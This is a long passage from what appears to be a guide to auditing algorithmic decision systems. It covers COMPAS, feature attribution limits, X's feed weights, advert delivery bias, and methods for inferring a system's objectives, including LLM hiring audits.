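In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out how Northpointe's violence score depends on age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum of five terms but does not state the weights. Only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, so a defendant with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. Rudin and colleagues plotted everyone's score against their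 age and treated the lower edge of the plot as the age term.

This edge was bent, although the guide's formula implies a straight line. The violence score fell by 0.205 per year of age until about 22, by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until about 48 and by 0.026 after that. A year of age therefore changed the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50.

The shape of the age curve affects the finding on race. ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age bands. If a band covers everyone under 25, the analysis treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, although their scores differ greatly. Age and race were correlated in the data, so part of the effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the score and tried to predict the remainder. Their random forest had a typical error of 0.460 on the violence score without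 race and 0.447 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This result shows only that someone can imitate the scores almost as well without knowing a defendant's race. The researchers had none of the answers to the 12 questions on work and education that feed into both scores, so they could not show that those questions treat Black and white defendants alike. They reasoned that this part of the questionnaire is highly correlated with race. Criminal history can also reflect where the police patrol.

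They also criticised Stevenson and Slobogin for using only linear models. This objection seems mistaken for age, because Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own category, which lets the curve take any shape. The missing questions are a better objection, because if young defendants are more often unemployed, a model without employment data will include some of the effect of unemployment in its estimate for age. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledged this but thought it made little practical difference, since young people get much higher scores either way. That is a fair answer for a judge who wants to know who scores high, but it doesn't help a reviewer work out which question to remove.

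Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the guide's formula a "clearly informal" description that was never meant to be technical. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the real formula may transform age, as they had inferred. They also asked how a practitioner was supposed to know that an equation was informal.

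Jackson and Mendoza were more persuasive on criminal history. Rudin and colleagues had found that it had surprisingly little influence on COMPAS scores, and they had listed people with long records and very low scores, including someone with 22 arrests and a violence score of 1 out of 10. But they had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, and they conceded that better data might reveal how the general score depends on criminal history. Their original finding may therefore be due mainly to their data.

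Even the number of inputs was disputed. Critics often cited the 137 items on the questionnaire. equivant wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier study, that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. The figures of six and 26 could both be right, since one input can combine the answers to several questions.

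Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring process. If so, an agency could settle much of the argument in an afternoon by changing a defendant's age, keeping the other answers fixed, and recalculating the score.

### Correlated features and equally accurate models

Suppose that in another lender's records every woman works part-time and every man works full-time. Three models are identical except that the first subtracts 0.10 from the score of every woman, the second subtracts 0.10 from the score of every part-time worker, and the third subtracts 0.05 for being a woman and 0.05 for working part-time. On these records, each person gets the same score from all three models, so the models are equally accurate.

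| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the gap attributed to sex | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Part attributed to part-time work | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A lender with the second model could truthfully report that sex has no influence, but women would be no better off. Zero influence for a protected attribute therefore proves little unless the reviewer also checks the proxies and counts approvals by group.

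Permutation importance can make both features in the third model look harmless. Shuffling either one moves a score by at most 0.05, compared with 0.10 for shuffling sex in the first model. Squared error grows with the square of the change, so if the scores are calibrated, each shuffle adds only a quarter as much error. A reviewer can avoid this by shuffling correlated features together, so that each person gets both values from the same borrower.

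Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among people who match on all the others. In their example, age and wealth are correlated and may both predict promotion. The conditional measure shows how much a model relies on information that wealth provides and age doesn't. This method avoids impossible combinations, but it is poorly suited to a fairness review. In the earlier example, all part-time workers are women, so shuffling sex among them changes nothing, and even the first model appears not to use sex.

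Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but many different models can still fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues deal with it by measuring a range. They choose a benchmark model, take every model of a given type whose error is at most slightly higher, and report the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among them. If the range for sex runs from 1.0 to 1.3, some accurate models ignore sex and others use it heavily. (A later section covers how to use that freedom to reduce a gap.)

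"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" examined COMPAS by studying many models that imitate its scores fairly well. It found that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. The features could also have a smaller influence that still matters to a defendant near a cut-off.

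*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) likewise measures importance across all the good models, because measures based on a single model are unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. If two equally good models rank sex and part-time work in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender switches between them, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

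A firm that retrains its model every month could therefore report a different "most important feature" each time while approving much the same people. Before relying on a ranking, a reviewer with the training data should retrain the model several times on random samples of the records and check whether the ranking stays the same. If sex and part-time work keep swapping places, the reviewer should report that their influence can't be separated using this data.

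### When attributions do no better than guessing

A Shapley value can mislead even without correlated features, including when the model has only one feature. The following example uses three models that score people by monthly income alone, with an equal number of past applicants at each income.

| Monthly income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| £2,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
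| £3,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| £4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average score is 0.6 in all three models. Someone who earns £2,000 also scores 0.6, so the Shapley value for income is zero in each. Yet earning £1,000 more would raise the person's score in the first model, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers any method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline, and where a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to include functions made of joined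 straight lines, which most neural networks can represent.

Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any model behaviour near a particular person. For example, a model's score can rise with income near that person even when income's attribution is zero. The reviewer therefore cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the score rises, falls or stays flat. In the worst case, a test based on the attribution is no more likely to detect a behaviour correctly than to raise a false alarm. This limit does not apply to models known to be linear.

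Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case proof might not matter much in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure only the effect of small changes to one person's feature values sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably. The experiments are weaker evidence about tree ensembles, which are common in lending, because they did not include any.

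Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials that made this mistake. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival result. The values could not establish that conclusion, although the theorem does not prove it wrong.

Despite the theorem, Shapley values still divide a score or a gap correctly by their own definition, but they are not a sound way to predict what the model would do if somebody changed a feature. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test ten features for small effects with over 90% reliability, provided the output cannot jump too suddenly. That is a modest number for a reviewer who can run the model directly, but probably too many for an outsider who has to fill in a web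 form each time.

### Findings that need a direct test

Developers can also make explanations that hide a feature's influence, so a reviewer should not rely on attributions that only the firm has calculated. Even attributions calculated in good faith support only some findings.

| Proposed finding | Is an attribution enough? | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| These features deserve a closer look | Yes | None needed |
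| Job status accounts for most of the gap in average scores | Yes, if the report states the baseline and any close correlations | None needed, but check how common the feature is in each group |
| The model does not use sex | No | Change only the recorded sex and score the same people again |
| The model does not disadvantage women | No | Compare approvals and errors by group |
| This applicant would have got the loan with a clean record | No | Change the record and score the applicant again |
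| Dropping a feature would narrow the gap | No | Retrain without the feature and measure the gap |

The difference matters most when a lender explains a refusal. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6 and refuses a woman who has a permanent job but has missed a payment. She scores 0.4, and a clean payment record would have raised her score to 0.7 and got her the loan. But measured against the weakest applicant, her Shapley values are 0.2 for the job and zero for the payment record. If the lender based its letter on those values, it would tell her that her payment record had no effect on her score.

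## Feeds and adverts ranked by weighted predictions

Social media feeds combine a complex model with a simple formula. The model predicts how a person will react to each post, and the formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The company chooses these weights, so they are assigned weights in the sense used earlier. They are also the objective, because they define which reactions the feed is designed to encourage.

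### A score built from predicted reactions

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, the software gathers well over a thousand candidate posts. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability *p* that this viewer will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The basic score is

score = (*w*_like × *p*_like) + (*w*_reply × *p*_reply) + (*w*_report × *p*_report) + …

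The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* describes ranking by weighted predictions as the general design of large platforms. The prediction models are trained only to be accurate, while the weights set how much each reaction counts. A reviewer who obtained only the training code would therefore record the wrong objective.

Twitter published its weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. The table applies three of these weights to two invented posts.

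| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Points, post A | Probability, post B | Points, post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.0250 | 10% | 0.0500 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.0675 | 0.1% | 0.0135 |
| Report | −369 | 0.004% | −0.0148 | 0.001% | −0.0037 |
| Total | | | 0.0777 | | 0.0598 |

The viewer is ten times as likely to like post A as to reply to it, but the predicted reply adds more to its score. Post A ranks first even though the viewer is twice as likely to like post B.

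*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) states that X has since reduced the reply weight to 5 and now weights a report at −234. With those weights and the same predictions, post A scores 0.0406 and post B scores 0.0527, so post B ranks first.

Reviewers should take the numbers from the published weights rather than commentary. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates a reply with 27 retweets, and some press reports still repeat the figure. But in the updated 2023 list, a reply counts as much as 27 likes or 13.5 retweets.

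### Why a large weight can have little influence

A ranking depends only on the differences between posts' scores. If every candidate had a 0.5% chance of a reply, the reply term would add 0.0675 to every score and leave the order unchanged. A rough measure of an action's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its predicted probability, which measures how much the prediction varies from post to post. The standard deviations below are invented.

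| Action | Size of weight | Standard deviation of the prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4 percentage points | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.3 points | 0.041 |
| Report | 369 | 0.002 points | 0.007 |

The weight on a report is 738 times the weight on a like, but here predicted reports move scores only about a third as much as predicted likes. The measure is rough because it treats the actions separately, although the predictions for likes and replies may be correlated.

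A large weight doesn't prove that the company cares most about that action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on X's 2026 code, cites a comment by the developers that the weights also account for how often each action happens. A rare action needs a large weight to have much effect. The formula applies the report weight of 234 to the chance that a particular viewer will report a post, so it does not subtract 234 each time somebody reports it. The blog post therefore rejects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing 234 by the like weight of 0.5.

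Units can mislead too. X's 2026 formula gives 0.004 for each second that it expects a viewer to spend on a post. Taken at face value, 30 seconds would add 0.12, more than the like and reply terms of post A put together. (The real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.)

The weighted sum also lets us split a gap in average scores between two groups of authors exactly, much like the split of the Austrian log-odds. The gap is the sum of each weight multiplied by the difference in the average predicted probability. Suppose posts by members of a religious minority get the usual predictions for likes and replies, but hostile viewers report them more often. If the average predicted chance of a report is 0.01% for these posts and 0.004% for others, the minority's posts lose an extra 369 × 0.00006 = 0.022, almost as much as post A gains from likes. The hostile reports therefore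 lower these posts in the ranking, even though the weight is the same for everyone.

### Multipliers after the sum

Platforms usually adjust the weighted sum to get the final score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets by paying Blue subscribers by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, warned that this did not mean two to four times as many views. A higher score brings more views and so more reactions, which feed into later predictions, so the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier.

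Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that by September 2025 X had removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. But the model that predicts reactions still used the subscription status of a post's author as an input, so any advantage could have moved from a multiplier that anyone could read into that model, which X had not released.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the 2026 code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%. One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about fifteenth place. These rules affect which authors' posts people see, so they belong in the record of the objective along with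 the weights.

### What X's code releases contained

In 2023 Twitter published the weights separately from the code. Narayanan explains that platforms store such numbers separately because they adjust them often, and Twitter had already changed the weights file once when he wrote. Twitter did not release the trained models or the data on users' behaviour, and he thought it could not do so without violating users' privacy. It also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules.

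Bekavac and Mayer audited the next major release, from September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code as far as the release allowed. The release contained 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. With those defaults every post would have scored zero, but X sets the real values while the system runs. An outsider could therefore see which reactions X predicted but not which ones raised a post's score. The permitted range for the weight on reports, −20,000 to 0, showed only that reports could not help a post.

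They found 13 points where working code depended on something X had not released. The unreleased parts included the ranking models and the instructions for Grok, X's large language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality. They also found 36 references to settings that appeared to be missing but belonged to old code the feed no longer used. A reviewer who did not check which code was in use could have accused X of hiding settings it no longer used.

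X published a rewritten system on 20 January 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The January release left out the weights "for security reasons", along with the trained model and its data. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called it a "redacted" version that outsiders could not use for an audit. An update on 15 May added software for running the whole ranking process, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

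X published the weights in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release also included the model configuration and the filters, and was 10 to 15 times larger than before. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. TechCrunch's list of the release's contents does not mention the training data. According to Social Media Today, copying a post's link had a weight of about 20, the highest positive weight in press accounts, while a reply, a quote and a share by direct message each had a weight of about 5.

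X also began letting people who had posted at least ten times in a month download a file of any labels it had put on their account or posts. A reviewer could recruit volunteers from two groups and compare how often X labels each group, though the volunteers may not be typical of their groups.

Even the August release cannot prove that X uses the published numbers, and accounts of the same change can differ. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the company had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code instead adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts from people who follow each other, making it 20, or four times the usual weight. The descriptions that platforms publish under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act would not show which weights X uses.

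### Engagement and what users say they want

The case for engagement weights is that people's actions are good evidence of what they like. Almost every visit produces some such evidence, whereas few people answer surveys. In randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with one that showed the newest posts first. Negative weights also give users some control by letting them tell the system what they don't want to see. Li and Gao add that a high reply weight makes sense if replying takes more thought than liking. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the reactions to posts linking to unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones, when the total number of reactions was the same.

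But an angry reply counts as much as a thoughtful one. In a post quoted by Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Bier acknowledged that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. People who replied angrily saw more of the same. He said the boost for friends' posts had greatly reduced the problem, although Engadget's reporter had not noticed an improvement. As often happens, the target differs from the goal, because X can record a reply but not whether the person was glad to have seen the post.

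In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how far engagement and user satisfaction diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

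The engagement-based feed showed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. Its political tweets made people feel worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. When the researchers instead ranked the collected tweets by how much each person said they valued them, anger and hostility fell, but people may have seen more posts that agreed with their own views.

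The study is strong evidence that what users engage with differs from what they say they want, because each person rated both sets. It does not show which weight was responsible. The engagement-based feed could also include posts from accounts the person did not follow, so differences in which posts were eligible may explain part of the result. The participants all lived in the United States and used the Chrome browser, and Twitter has changed its formula several times since.

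The study found that partisanship, hostility and worse feelings about the other side increased for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, so it also does not show that the feed treated one group worse than another. A fairness review has to decide whether to compare viewers, who may see more or less harmful content, or authors, who may reach more or fewer people. Milli and colleagues studied viewers. Twitter's own research, which Bekavac and Mayer cite, compared political parties and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

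Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X showed more ragebait to people who called themselves Democrats. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports that the reason is unclear. Identical weights for both parties could still produce this result if Democrats were more likely to reply to posts that angered them.

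### Adverts: a bid multiplied by a prediction

Advertising platforms use a similar formula when several adverts compete for the same space on someone's screen:

total value = (bid × predicted action rate) + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click or a job application. It acts as a weight, but the advertiser, not the platform, sets it. Quality adjusts for things such as complaints about the advert. The platform normally shows the advert with the highest total.

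Suppose a warehouse bids £10 for each job application and asks the platform to show its advert to men and women alike. The only competing advert is for shoes, and the quality adjustment is zero for both adverts.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of applying for the job | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Total value of the job advert | £0.04 | £0.06 |
| Total value of the shoe advert | £0.05 | £0.05 |
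| Advert shown | Shoes | Job |

If these figures held for everyone, only men would see the job, although the employer never asked for that. The same can happen even if the predictions for men and women are equal. If both had a 0.5% chance of applying, showing the job advert would be worth £0.05 for each person. A shoe company that valued showing its own advert at £0.07 for a woman and £0.03 for a man would outbid the employer for every woman.

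A reviewer needs to distinguish these causes because they require different remedies. Correcting the predictions could solve the first problem but would not affect the second, which comes from other advertisers' bids.

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) documented the second cause in a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. The advert was meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. Women who saw it were no less likely than men to click, so lack of interest could not explain the gap. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so a system that optimised for the cheapest views showed the advert more often to men.

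In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied the role of Facebook's predictions by buying adverts for different jobs and kinds of housing, all with the same targeting. The adverts reached audiences with different mixes of men and women, or of Black and white users. To find out why, the researchers also ran adverts with pictures that were too transparent for people to see but that software could still detect. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's automated analysis of the pictures was steering the adverts before users could react.

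A platform could reply that some jobs attract more qualified men than women, so an accurate prediction will produce an uneven audience. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same qualifications at companies whose workforces had different shares of women, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook's delivery reflected the existing difference between the workforces, while LinkedIn's showed no comparable skew. Equal qualifications don't guarantee equal interest, so the test cannot rule out every innocent explanation. But if women rarely see an advert, few of them will apply, and the platform will gather little evidence that its prediction was wrong.

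### The Meta settlement

The US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the delivery of housing adverts, and the two sides settled in June 2022. Meta agreed to build what it calls a variance reduction system, which compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone eligible to see it under the advertiser's targeting. If the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race, the system adjusts later auctions to bring them closer together. Meta also said it would extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

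In the warehouse example, women might make up half of the eligible audience but only 35% of the people who have seen the advert so far. If the platform multiplied the advert's total value for women by 1.3, that value would rise from £0.04 to £0.052, and the advert would outrank the shoe advert. The platform could keep the multiplier until the audience was balanced. This method works whether the gap came from predictions or from rival bids, so nobody has to establish the cause first.

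The system constrains the result without changing the bids or predictions. It also takes the eligible audience as given. A landlord who advertised only in a mostly white suburb could pass the comparison perfectly, because the people who saw the advert would match those he had chosen to include.

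## Inferring the objective from outputs alone

Researchers studying Facebook's advert delivery could not see its predictions, so they bought adverts and tracked who saw them. Similarly, reviewers of scoring systems often cannot see the target definition, weights or code. Some can submit invented applicants and see the results, while others have only a file of past decisions.

### Changing one attribute at a time

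In a paired query, the reviewer submits two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as sex, and compares the results. In a factorial query, the reviewer varies several attributes and submits every combination. Factorial queries take more work, but they can reveal effects that paired queries miss. Suppose an employer's screening tool gives these scores to four versions of the same CV.

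| | No career gap | One-year career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Woman | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A reviewer who changed only the sex on a CV without a gap would find no difference in the output. Comparing all four combinations of sex and gap shows that a gap lowers the output by 0.04 for a man and 0.16 for a woman.

The number of versions doubles with every yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes need 1,024 versions of each CV. A reviewer who can't submit that many can test a random selection of combinations. Starting from many different CVs also helps, since an effect on one may not appear on another. Submitting the versions in random order is useful in case the system changes during the test.

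A CV seldom states the applicant's ethnicity, so reviewers usually signal it with a name. But a name can also suggest age or social class. Using many names for each group makes it less likely that one unusual name produces the result.

None of this reveals what the builders were trying to predict. The extra penalty for women with career gaps could come from a model trained to predict who will stay for two years, a model trained on managers' past choices, or a weight somebody picked by hand.

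### Fitting a readable model to past scores

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for reviewers who cannot submit queries. It needs a file of past cases that gives each person's features, their score and what happened to them later. The reviewer then takes four steps:

1. Train a "mimic" model to predict the secret system's scores from the features.
2. Train an "outcome" model on the same people and features to predict what actually happened.
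3. Put the two on the same scale, if the secret scores do not already rise in step with the outcomes.
4. Subtract each feature's effect in the outcome model from its effect in the mimic model, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Both models have to be additive, meaning each adds up a separate curve for each feature and, if necessary, for pairs of features. Otherwise the subtraction in the last step would make no sense. Suppose that a missed payment lowers a lender's secret score by 0.30 but lowers actual repayment by only 0.20, with the other features held constant. The lender is then penalising late payers more than their repayment justifies, perhaps because it counts defaults twice or is predicting something other than repayment.

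Tan and colleagues first tried the method on systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple formula for finding weapons in New York police stops, which gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. A mimic model trained on 126,457 stops recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Another was the Chicago police's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said they used eight of the 16 features in the data. The mimic model relied on those eight and not on the others, which included race and sex.

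The comparison can also suggest that a system is out of date. At Lending Club, an American online lender, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, during the housing crisis, than for later loans. The company's ratings reflected this difference much more weakly, possibly because the company was slow to update its model.

The method worked badly on COMPAS, the American risk score. Every mimic model, including a random forest, was typically off by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. To find out why, Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing features. If the secret system uses a feature that predicts the outcome but isn't in the reviewer's file, the mimic and outcome models will tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems.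 A likely reason is that the public data lack the questionnaire answers on work and education.

This weakens another finding, that the mimic model rated Black defendants as higher risk, and white defendants as lower risk, than their later records justified. The mimic model's race curve could reflect the missing answers, so the finding does not establish that COMPAS uses race.

### Working out whose benefit a rule values

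A third method starts from who gets help and asks what values would make those decisions sensible. Suppose a charity gives grants that each cost 30, measured on the same scale as their benefit. It helps members of group A whose benefit exceeds 10 and members of group B whose benefit exceeds 15. If the charity is acting consistently, it makes a grant whenever

weight × benefit > cost

The two sides are equal at group A's cut-off, so group A's weight is 30/10 = 3. Group B's weight is 30/15 = 2. The rule therefore gives a unit of benefit to A 1.5 times the weight of the same benefit to B. A different cost that was the same for both groups would change the weights but not their ratio. If a grant to group B cost 45 because its members lived in remote villages, both weights would be 3 and the rule would be treating the groups equally.

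The reviewer has to compare the cut-offs, not the recipients' average benefit. Suppose the charity uses a cut-off of 10 for both groups. The recipients in group A gain 11 and 13, and those in group B gain 11 and 29. The averages are 12 and 20, which would wrongly suggest that group B had to meet a higher standard.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give the general version. Let *c* be the cost of helping someone, and let *b*(x) be the average benefit to people with features x, meaning their outcome with help minus their outcome without it. If *b*(x) is positive, the implied weight *ω*(x) satisfies

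- *ω*(x) > *c* / *b*(x) if the rule helps everyone with features x
- *ω*(x) < *c* / *b*(x) if it helps none of them
- *ω*(x) = *c* / *b*(x) if it helps some of them at random

Most decisions therefore give only an upper or lower limit on the weight. A grant to a member of group A who gains 12 shows that the weight is above 2.5, and a refusal to someone who would gain 9 shows that it is below 3.33. Kasy and Abebe propose these weights as a measure of how much social power different people have, since a rule that puts a high weight on someone's welfare in effect serves that person's interests.

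### The weights implied by a cash-transfer programme

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The programme ranked households by a poverty score. The government chose at random which of 506 villages would join first, so that researchers could measure how much different households gained.

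They first estimated how the money changed each household's consumption and its children's sick days and school absences. They then looked for the weights on households and outcomes that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

Indigenous households ranked much higher than others. Before accounting for how much households benefited, being indigenous raised a household's priority by 0.606 on a logarithmic scale. But indigenous households also gained more from the money, particularly in consumption. Once the researchers took this into account, the implied weight on an indigenous household was 0.174 lower on the same scale, or about 16% lower, than on a similar non-indigenous one. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) points out that a critic who saw only the ranking might have accused the programme of favouritism.

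The size and even the direction of the final figure depend on the researchers' assumptions. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated benefits differently and put the weight 11.7% lower. The main estimate also assumes that an extra peso matters less to a household that consumes more. When Björkegren and colleagues instead counted every peso equally, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking suggested. There is good evidence that larger benefits explain much of indigenous households' priority, but only weak evidence that the programme undervalued them.

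The method also requires an assumption about which household characteristics the rule could give weight to. The researchers assumed, for instance, that PROGRESA gave no weight to the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, although this number affected how much the household gained. Without a characteristic that affects a household's gain but not its weight, weights on households alone could explain any ranking, whatever the benefits.

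A reviewer can compare implied weights with what the institution says it values, or with what the public wants. In a 2023 survey, 429 Mexican residents gave answers that put slightly more weight on indigenous households than on others. A revised poverty score from 2003 implied almost the same weight. These comparisons don't prove what the programme's designers intended in 1997. The designers built the original score to identify poor households, so they may not have chosen the weights it implied.

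### Two lenders with the same approvals

Björkegren and colleagues note that a rule that puts poor households first could reflect a higher weight on the poor, equal weights if the poor benefit more, or even a higher weight on the rich if the poor benefit much more. Measuring the benefits can settle which explanation is right. But decision-makers with different objectives sometimes make the same decision in every case.

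Suppose two lenders, like the earlier one, earn £100 on a good loan and lose £300 on a bad one, so their threshold is again 0.75. Both can tell groups A and B apart, even if only through a proxy such as postcode.

The misinformed lender wants only to maximise profit, but its records miss one in six of the repayments made by group B, perhaps because many members pay in cash at a branch. It therefore estimates their chance of repaying at five-sixths of the true figure. The biased lender has accurate records but counts £100 earned from group B as if it were worth only £33. This raises its threshold for group B to 300/(300 + 33), or 0.90.

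| Group | True chance of repaying | Misinformed lender's estimate (threshold 0.75) | Biased lender's threshold | Decision by both lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Approve |
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Approve |
| B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Refuse |

These lenders would give the same answer to every yes-or-no query, so no set of such queries could distinguish them, and a mimic model would be identical for both. A reviewer who used the true repayment chances to infer the implied weights would conclude that both lenders undervalue group B. That conclusion describes their decisions correctly but is wrong about the misinformed lender's aim.

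Kasy and Abebe add that a lender's features may predict repayment less well for one group. In that case, a profit-maximising lender with accurate records could still treat the groups differently.

To separate the explanations, the reviewer needs evidence from inside the lender or from a later change:

- **Repayment records from another source.** Bank statements would reveal the misinformed lender's missing repayments and would match the biased lender's files.
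- **The estimated chance of repayment, before the threshold.** For a member of group B who only just gets a loan, the misinformed lender's estimate would be 0.75 and the biased lender's 0.90.
- **The code and memos for the threshold.** These might contain a separate rule for group B, or for the postcodes where its members live.
- **What happens after a correction.** If somebody repaired the misinformed lender's records and retrained its model, it would approve more of group B. If a lender knew that it was turning away profitable customers and kept its rule anyway, ignorance would no longer be a good explanation.

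The reviewer can report, without knowing why, that both lenders hold group B to a higher standard. But the right remedy depends on the reason, because better records would help applicants to the misinformed lender but not to the biased one.

### Language models that score people

An employer can ask a large language model to rate a CV from 1 to 10. Like other neural networks, the model has no single weight for experience or education. The instructions in the prompt are part of the scoring rule, so the reviewer should test the employer's exact wording. The model can also give different answers to the same input, so the reviewer needs to repeat each query.

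*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts a design that researchers had used to test human employers. It creates four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, and differ only in whether their name is associated with Black or white Americans. An extension presents each candidate as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. This can show whether a model treats Black women differently from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict.

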